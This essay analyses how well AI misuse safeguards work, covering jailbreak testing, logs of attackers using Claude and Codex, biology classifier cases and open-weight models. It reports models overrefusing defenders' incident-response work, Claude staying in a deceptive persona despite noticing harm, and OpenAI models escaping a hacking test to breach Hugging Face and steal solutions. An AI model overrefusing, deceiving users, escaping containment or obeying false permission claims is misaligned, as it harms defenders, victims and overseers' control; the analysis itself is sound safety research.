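Davies attributes the progress to companies' spending on safeguards. In a competition that AISI ran with the company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and models' scores on a science test accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack. A provider therefore can't expect misuse to become harder just because its next model is more capable.

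More recent results are similar. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies' team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

Measuring how much effort it takes to break safeguards is more useful than recording only whether they can be broken, because it indicates who could break them. Almost anyone can spend ten minutes on a publicly known attack. Seven hours of expert work is too much for a casual attacker but well within the means of an intelligence service. A longer attack also usually leads to more blocked requests, which gives the provider more chances to notice the account and close it.

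The measure has weaknesses too, because it depends on the testers' skill, tools and choice of task. AISI warned that the time it spent on Fable 5 did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others, because the testing period was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

It also measures the effort of finding a jailbreak, not the effort of using one. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and shares it with 100 people before the provider repairs the weakness, the work comes to about four minutes per person. Automation could reduce the effort further. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Where such a tool exists, the money, requests and accounts it uses up are a better measure of how hard the next attack will be than expert hours.

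### A scale for jailbreaks

Measuring effort also leaves out what an attacker gains. After the dispute over Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft four-axis scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | Question | What makes the score low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Widely available tools can do the same |
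| Breadth | On how many different targets and tasks does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

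The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors may raise the level that the sum gives, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

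Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. If a jailbreak had led a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, it would have scored high on capability gain because it gave attackers something new. A jailbreak that led a current model to the same flaw would be rated CJS-0, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it.

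This is a sensible way to connect a broken safeguard to real harm, but it makes the rating depend on which example the assessor picks. Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0 for the flaws the researchers tried, since weaker models found them too, but it might score much higher for an undiscovered flaw. Governments will probably want someone other than the provider to do the scoring, particularly when a high score could take a product off the market.

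### What attackers left on the server

In June 2026, the security research group OALABS (Open Analysis) published an account of one attacker's use of AI agents. The attacker had broken into a server and installed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on it to attack other targets. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to the researchers. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions, including the prompts, the models' reasoning and every block by a safeguard.

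The sessions and other files documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude researched the exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the exploits and collected the data. The attacker presented the work as an authorised security exercise, a claim the hospital administrator might make truthfully.

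The safeguards blocked the attacker ten times, nine times in Claude and once in Codex. Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, and the models often identified this as probably not part of a legitimate exercise. By then the attacker had already stolen the data. The attacker eventually got a list of ways to profit, including extortion, but the logs contain no proof that anyone paid.

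This timing fits the argument from missing context. The attacker's requests became clearly different from an authorised tester's only once there was data to sell, so a safeguard that depends on that difference acts too late to protect the victim's data.

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* mentions that the researchers ran into several Claude policy blocks while building a tool to analyse the logs. They advise against stricter refusals, which they think would hurt defenders more than attackers.

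The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old by the time of the report. The logs are good evidence that an unverified claim of authority was enough to misuse those models. They provide no evidence about whether such a claim would work on Fable 5, whose classifiers are meant to block penetration testing regardless of who asks.

### A wider collection of logs

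Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, collected prompt logs from many attackers. The attackers had exposed these logs online by mistake, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* explains. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Across models and platforms, the researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks, and attackers often needed only to say that they had permission.

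Some refusals did hinder attackers. One person with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model began to object as it became clear that the person controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. It had already built the basic tool by then, but the person had to argue constantly to get further repairs.

In another case, a Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model refused, so the attacker switched to an uncensored one. The refusal delayed the attacker but did not prevent the resulting attacks, which included copying a database with over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

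A third attacker, a French speaker with modest programming skills, used AI to turn public research about a known web vulnerability into a system for stealing passwords and source code. The system's target list had 9,180 machines, and the recovered files contain material from 54 of them. Talos found instructions, tools and results but no conversations, so nobody can tell whether a model ever refused.

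The collection also includes people who may not be criminals. Some appeared to be looking for vulnerabilities to report for bug bounties, and Talos judged at least one to be a legitimate researcher. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the person was working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. If professional investigators can't tell from a person's logs and tools, a model that sees one conversation has little chance of doing so.

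Talos found that skill still mattered. Novices could produce working malicious tools but struggled to improve them or use them effectively. One fairly junior security practitioner had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Experts built platforms that ran entire intrusions unattended, or found many previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### What providers have caught

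Providers can also find misuse in their own records, even when the attackers never expose their files. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The model's training had not prevented the operation, but Anthropic's monitoring detected suspicious activity in mid-September.

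Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every kind of attacker it had investigated now worked this way. The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected Russian state hackers used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. A lone political activist stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing election campaigns.

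Anthropic judges how much AI contributed from the speed, scale and depth of each operation, without a comparison group. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so not all of the damage is due to Claude. The activist's campaign is better evidence of uplift, because Anthropic believes that such a campaign would until recently have required several skilled people.

Fraud is just as hard to see from inside a conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users within two weeks. The studio told users the service was fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious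 illness, but continued anyway. Better training might correct those cases, but in most of the conversations Claude had no sign of the deception.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models, and the only misuse case involving either was distillation. This is what one would expect if the new safeguards worked. However, Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period, and criminals may not have switched to it yet. Any jailbreak that escaped the monitoring would also be missing from the report.

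Other companies' disclosures have similar limits. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report said the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly adding AI to their old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. That judgement is now over a year old. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's threat intelligence group identified a criminal using an exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The exploit targeted a previously unknown vulnerability, and *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind that the group has found.

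### Biologists who ran into the filter

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in biology. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It investigated them because their work could support weapons development and because they had hidden their locations to use Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

| Subject of the research | What the classifiers did | What happened |
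|---|---|---|
| Changes that could help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity | Blocked every exchange about the grant application | The platform the researchers used began sending such requests to more permissive models |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked such work on the stronger models | The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
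| Animal venoms as a source of medicines | Largely did not block, by design | Claude helped build a collection of toxins and a system for optimising them |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Largely did not block, by design | Claude also helped write progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

The first two cases are the clearest field evidence that a classifier can work. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimates that the weak models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given. Both the bird flu researcher and the chikungunya researchers continued their projects, and Claude later gave the chikungunya researchers editorial help with their results. The classifier reduced the help these people got from Anthropic's best models but didn't stop their research, which may have been legitimate.

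A block can also alert the provider to suspicious activity. The blocked chikungunya application prompted Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform that served dozens of life scientists while hiding their location. The company closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

In the last three cases, the classifiers worked as Anthropic had intended. It had designed them to keep novices from getting known weapons, not to stop an expert from designing new compounds that could become either painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harm.

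### Attackers who leave no logs

None of these collections shows what share of attackers the safeguards stop. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a break-in. The safeguards stop 900 of them, who give up after a refusal, while the other 100 persist and succeed. If ten of those 100 later expose their logs by mistake, investigators will see only successful attackers and could wrongly conclude that the safeguards never work.

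Now suppose that only 100 people try, all of them succeed, and ten again expose their logs. The investigators have the same evidence, although this time the safeguards stopped nobody. Someone who gives up after five minutes has built no tools and broken into no servers, so they leave little for investigators to recover.

Recovered logs also over-represent careless attackers. The attacker in the OALABS case asked Claude for help with a CV that contained the attacker's full name. More careful criminals may be better at getting past safeguards, or may avoid commercial models.

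Providers' reports have a different bias because they cover only the misuse the provider detected. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It also decides which failures to publish and how much uplift to attribute to its own product.

These sources can still prove that particular failures happened, but not that safeguards are useless. The OALABS logs prove that a person with little skill got a widely used model to help break into companies, and one such case refutes a claim that the model's safeguards prevented this. Providers could estimate deterrence better, because they could count how many accounts stop after a first block, how many rephrase the request and how many move to a weaker model. Even then, many of the people who gave up would be defenders.

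### How much a failure helps a novice

A broken safeguard does little damage if the answer doesn't help the person who gets it. Researchers can measure how much people benefit from a model by running an uplift trial, in which they give some people access to the model and compare their results with those of people who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic material. They were randomly assigned to work with language models or with only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

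These percentages amount to about four and five people. When almost everyone fails, a trial of this size can't distinguish a useless model from a moderately helpful one. The results for separate tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

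A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found much more uplift in work done at a computer. Novices answered difficult biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who used the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information despite the safeguards.

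The two results are compatible. A model can explain a procedure, but a novice also has to keep cells alive, notice contamination and repeat a step that failed. In 2025, the difficulty of this practical work still protected the public when a chatbot answered a question it should have refused.

How much it protects the public now is less certain. AISI found that models could be up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which is the kind of help a struggling novice needs. But that test did not measure how well novices do laboratory work with a model's help. The laboratory trial is therefore reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but not about a jailbroken model as capable as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic thinks could help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

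A hacker can use an AI's answer to cause harm without any laboratory work. An AI agent can write an exploit, run it and correct its own mistakes, which is how a person with vague instructions breached 14 companies. The OALABS and Talos cases were not controlled trials, so nobody knows what the same people would have done without AI. Some would have used existing tools to exploit the same well-known weaknesses. But the OALABS researchers thought the agent supplied much of the skill the attacker lacked, and the sessions support that view.

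### Speed bump or barrier?

Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards like Fable 5's are "speed bumps rather than barricades". They slow attackers down, but Maor thinks they are unlikely to stop those with the time, resources and motivation to keep looking for a way through. AISI has broken every system it tested, which supports this view, and Anthropic also expects people to find some jailbreaks.

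A safeguard that only slows attackers can still prevent a lot of harm. A criminal who expects to make a few hundred dollars from attacking a small company may not bother with a jailbreak that takes a day of expert work. Delay also helps when defenders use the time to repair flaws before attackers find them.

The best argument for safeguards that skilled attackers can bypass is that they could still stop the people who would gain most from the model. Novices need a lot of help and may not know how to get past a strong safeguard, while experts who can get past it may need the model less. In biology, stopping novices would be valuable even if every intelligence service had a jailbreak, because novices far outnumber skilled weapon makers.

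This only works if breaking the safeguard takes skill. With the older models in the OALABS and Talos logs, attackers often needed only a false claim, which a novice can make as easily as an expert. Fable 5's safeguards were much harder for testers to break, at least in cybersecurity. But skill with language models is different from skill in biology or hacking, and Anthropic's severity scale scores them separately. Someone who is good at jailbreaks but knows no biology could break the safeguard and still gain a lot, or could pass the jailbreak on to others.

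If a safeguard only slows a determined group down, its value depends on whether somebody notices the attempt during the delay. Anthropic interrupted the 2025 espionage campaign because it was monitoring the traffic, but the group had already broken into some of its targets.

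## What do safeguards achieve when unguarded models are available?

An attacker blocked by one model's safeguards can try another model, and so can a defender blocked by mistake. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to do this as a defender in July 2026, just after a break-in.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

From 9 to 13 July, an AI agent acting without human direction attacked Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers. The agent stole credentials and reached several internal systems before the security team detected it and shut it out.

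The team then had to work out what the agent had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which mixed real damage with decoy activity. The company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the agent had touched. This work usually takes days, but with AI the team eventually did it in hours.

A model can only analyse an attack by reading it, so the team first tried sending large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code to leading models through their providers' APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, Hugging Face wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), and they refused a large part of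 the work. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. The agent had split up and encrypted many of its commands. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face wrote that open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, had helped it decipher most of them. Hugging Face also found that the only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that this decoding recovered about four times as many leaked secrets as the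 first automated scan. This matters because an intruder can use any stolen password that the victim doesn't replace.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which providers run for their customers.

At that point Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. They had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left out the classifiers that protect its public products, to measure the most the models could do.

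The case is poor evidence about misuse, because nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face and no criminal could have rented them in that state. It is much better evidence of how safeguards can hinder a defender, although Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include an estimate of the time lost.

### A benign request by Anthropic's own definition

Anthropic had already published its list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should allow. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) first recorded the announcement on 3 July, six days before the intrusion began. Anthropic classes log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering malicious software as benign. It says any blocks on such work are likely to be false positives, so by its own standard most of Fable's refusals were mistakes.

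Classifiers could easily mistake investigators for attackers, because both may paste in the same encrypted command, investigators to learn what it does and attackers to reuse it. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, so a long log full of real attacks may look more dangerous than an attacker's short question. Some of the investigators' work may also have gone beyond what Anthropic allows, because rebuilding an exploit to see what it could reach is close to developing one.

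Still, the request probably contained more evidence of its purpose than "fix this code" did. An attacker seldom has thousands of time-stamped events from the victim's own monitoring, so a classifier could learn to give such logs some weight. It could not rely on them completely, because an attacker could disguise malicious code as a log and ask the model to explain or complete it.

Fallback to Opus would not have solved the problem, because Hugging Face found that Opus refused much of the work too.

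### Defenders who move their work elsewhere

Security researchers had complained about Fable 5 since its launch. Rob T. Lee, then chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO in June that the system was diverting his routine incident response and forensic work from Fable 5. The law firm Mishcon de Reya tested the model and found that routine work of no use to an attacker triggered its safeguards. One researcher quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* said that even asking for a code review triggered them.

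In the same article, Matt Suiche, who works at the security company Tolmo, defended the strict start, saying it was better to catch too many people at first "and to relax the guardrails over time". Anthropic relaxed them in September, but by then some customers had begun to look for alternatives. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

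In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group that collected attackers' logs, uses the title term for the friction that arises when safeguards meant for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. When a model refuses to explain an exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand, which takes valuable time during an attack. Bianco argues that defenders used to accept this because the leading hosted models were much better than the alternatives. Since then, safeguards have become stricter and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse, and to keep a substitute ready or use a model that does not refuse at all.

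His claim that attackers face no such penalty goes too far. In logs that Talos published the same month, refusals slowed down two attackers. But the delays were small, and attackers can usually choose when to work, unlike defenders in the middle of an incident.

Bianco also points out that Hugging Face was unusually well prepared, because its business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital or a small manufacturer may have neither the hardware nor the staff to run one, but it can sometimes rent access instead. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude found a flaw, but the safeguards stopped it while it was fixing the problem. The engineer then switched to open-weight models hosted in the European Union, such as Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, which demonstrated the flaw, helped to repair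 it and checked the repair. Renting a model takes little preparation, but the defender has to trust another company with the data.

Anthropic and OpenAI run schemes that give vetted security workers fewer restrictions, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme after the incident. Such access comes too late for a defender who has not applied before an attack. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the break-in, argued for SANS that a defender's fallback should be a model it has already tested, rather than an exception process.

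Nobody knows how much security work has moved to open-weight models. The only evidence is individual accounts, several of them from sources with a stake in open models. Hugging Face's business depends on such models. Mari DeGrazia, who recommends local models for some investigations in *When Frontier Models Say No*, teaches a course on using them, although she also advises against using only local ones. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator who campaigns for open models, mentions in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that his team had a similar experience, but gives no details there. The accounts are consistent with each other about what went wrong, and with Anthropic's admission that its safety margin was large.

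Defenders can switch to another model only if it is legal to use. Some American policymakers want to ban Chinese models from the country because they might contain hidden backdoors. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that the risk is real but points out that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help.

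### Harm that another tool could do anyway

Attackers can also switch to another model, which limits what any safeguard can achieve. If a model refuses to write malicious software and the attacker gets an equally good program from another model ten minutes later, the refusal has prevented almost nothing. A safeguard prevents only the harm that the attacker could not do with the next-best tool. Researchers call this added harm the model's marginal risk. It is the same idea as uplift, except that the comparison must include other AI models as well as search engines and textbooks.

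Suppose a safeguard blocks B attackers. Each would have done damage H with the guarded model and could do damage h with the best alternative. If a share s of them switch to that alternative and the rest give up, the safeguard prevents damage of

B × (H − s × h)

Take a safeguard that blocks 80 attackers a month, each of whom would have done 10,000 dollars of damage. A provider that ignored the alternatives would credit it with preventing 800,000 dollars. The true figure depends on how good the alternative is and how many attackers use it:

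| | Half of the attackers switch | All of them switch |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative does 60% as much damage | $560,000 | $320,000 |
| The alternative has caught up | $400,000 | $0 |

The benefit of a safeguard also depends on how long the gap lasts. If the alternative catches up after six months and all attackers switch to it, the safeguard prevents $1.92 million of damage in a year, a fifth of the amount the provider would have claimed. If only half of them switch, it prevents $5.76 million, or three fifths. In this example, getting attackers to give up prevents more damage than staying ahead of the alternative.

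A provider that keeps releasing better models always has some abilities to protect that unguarded models lack, but each ability stays unavailable elsewhere for only a limited time.

The argument became political after the Hugging Face case. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), Forlini quotes David Sacks, who saw no point in restricting American models on "tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". A month earlier, Sacks had defended the export controls on Fable 5, partly because a hole in its safeguards might expose Mythos's hacking abilities. The two positions are compatible if Chinese models could do the log analysis but could not match Mythos. But his objection to restrictions holds only in the bottom right corner of the table, where the alternative is equally good and every attacker uses it. Ng quotes Sacks with approval in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*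 (2026) but still wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests.

The reasoning can also become circular. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by naming other companies' models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If every company reasons like this, each can drop a safeguard because the others' models are available, and together they create the danger that each calls unavoidable. The available alternative may also be a model with weak safeguards rather than none. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests by the non-profit Far.ai, which turned up universal jailbreaks by the hundred in two such models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI. Those companies can still repair their products, so their weak safeguards are a poor reason for others to drop theirs, and a worse one than published weights, which nobody can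 take back.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated company networks. The main network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For open models from the first nine months of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

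The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had examined Fable 5's safeguards, reached similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects later estimates, and The Decoder reports one by Lyptus Research based on 291 offensive hacking tasks.

| Source | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
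|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
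| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models, offensive hacking | 5.7 months |

These figures agree surprisingly well, given that the groups used different tests, but they may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because public questions can end up in a model's training data. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 clearly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that it had written itself.

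A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more damage the better model could do. Closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. In CAISI's evaluation on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, later scored 32 per cent, according to CAISI. But TechInformed reports that it did not achieve full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

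For those comparisons, the testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards. Most attackers can't do that, so they have to choose between a strong model that will probably block them and a weaker one that won't. For someone who is bad at jailbreaking, the weaker model may already be more useful. The weaker model is also cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with Opus 4.6.

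### Refusals in published weights

Open-weight models refuse some requests. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. Well-known jailbreaks did not help much and often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave the model ten exploit-building tasks without any malicious framing, it never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns.

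In starker results from the non-profit SaferAI, reported by The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when users state bad intentions, which would stop only attackers careless enough to do so.

AISI says that anyone with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training, so even those refusals may not last. The training changes how a model responds but leaves its abilities in place, and people have developed ways to remove the refusals afterwards, known as abliteration. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models. CAISI did not test models with their refusals removed, so its results show only how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2 without altering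 it.

Developers of open models have few options before release. Some try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and used the time to test and strengthen its controls. Once the weights are public, Z.ai can improve the service on its own servers, but it can't change or withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

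### Time to patch

Supporters of safeguards can still argue that a few months' delay is useful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed model can look for flaws in their software, fix them and distribute the fixes before attackers have an open model that could find the same flaws. Anthropic followed this logic when it gave Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and operators of critical software.

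The reply works best for flaws that only the strongest models can find, in software whose makers can fix it quickly. Defenders must also be able to use the strong model in the meantime. A safeguard that blocks ordinary defenders as well as attackers preserves the lead mainly for the few organisations with special access.

Safeguards work less well once a fix is public. The makers of open-source software often publish the code of a fix before they ship it to users, and attackers can use that code to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers with an open model a few months behind the best can therefore already do this, and stricter safeguards on Fable would not stop them. If strong models help defenders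 publish many more fixes, attackers will also have more of them to study. Shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it would help.

Defenders still need time to install fixes. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that open models give every defender the same capabilities. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. This is a good argument against publishing dangerous models. It also weakens the case for relying on a lead of four to seven months over open models, because a hospital that takes a year to replace its old systems will still be exposed when those models catch up.

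Delay helps defenders less in biology than in hacking, because immune systems can't be patched like software, and stockpiling vaccines or improving disease surveillance can take years. Delay still has some value because it postpones the danger. But nobody has measured the gap between open and closed models as carefully in biology as in hacking. SaferAI places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in biology too, but it compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, not Fable 5. If Fable 5 can give a malicious actor capabilities that are available nowhere else, as Anthropic believes, its biology classifiers provide real protection until somebody publishes a comparable model.

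### Attackers who use what is convenient

The other reply is that many attackers never switch. Capable open-weight models were available throughout the period the recovered logs cover, yet attackers still used Claude and Codex to break into companies. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse from March 2025 onwards, and found that 560 had used its models to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. The pattern may extend beyond hackers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the militant group Boko Haram plans attacks in Nigeria mostly with closed models.

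This suggests that s in the formula is well below 1, at least for some kinds of attacker. A scammer who wants a few letters may not bother to find another model. But the ban data can't show how low s is, because a company's records leave out people who used another model instead. The attackers in the logs also had little reason to switch while a false claim of permission was often enough to get help, and stricter safeguards give them more reason to do so.

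Switching can take little effort. After a refusal, the attacker interested in Telegram applications turned to an uncensored model. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application redirected such requests to more permissive models, so the researchers may not have had to switch models themselves. Bianco writes that state-sponsored hackers moved to models on their own servers after being banned from the leading hosted models.

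Convenience therefore protects the public mainly from people with little patience or skill. There are many such people, and stopping them is worthwhile, particularly in fraud. Professional criminals and intelligence services, who can do the most damage per person, are also the most likely to have a second model ready. A count of blocked attackers would obscure this difference because it would weight a swindler and an intelligence service equally.

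Fallback may have an advantage here over outright refusal. A person who still gets an answer from a weaker Claude model has less reason to leave, and Anthropic can keep monitoring the account. The bird flu researcher, for example, stayed with two of Anthropic's weakest models. On a private copy of GLM-5.2, the same researcher would have had a more capable assistant, and Anthropic would have had no record of the work.

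## Can providers judge something better than the request?

A provider that judges only the request has to guess what the user will do with the answer. It can also consider what the answer would make possible, how an account is used over several weeks, or who holds the account. Another option is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training, so that there is less for anyone to misuse.

### Grading the answer

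In August 2025, OpenAI described a training method called safe-completion, which judges what the model writes instead of what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of ordinary refusal training with two requests for the electrical details of setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full. The other opens by asking how to light the charge, and o3 refused, although the answer would have contained the same information.

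Safe-completion training has two stages. First, a reasoning model writes example answers with access to the safety policy. It answers harmless requests in full, gives general guidance without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and declines and suggests alternatives when even general guidance would break the policy. The new model learns to imitate these examples without seeing the policy.

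In the second stage, the new model writes its own answers, and two reward models score each one between 0 and 1. One score, s, measures how well the answer keeps to the policy, with serious violations getting 0. The other, h, measures helpfulness, which includes offering useful alternatives and explaining a refusal clearly. The reward is

r = h × s

Some invented scores show how this works for the fireworks request:

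| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
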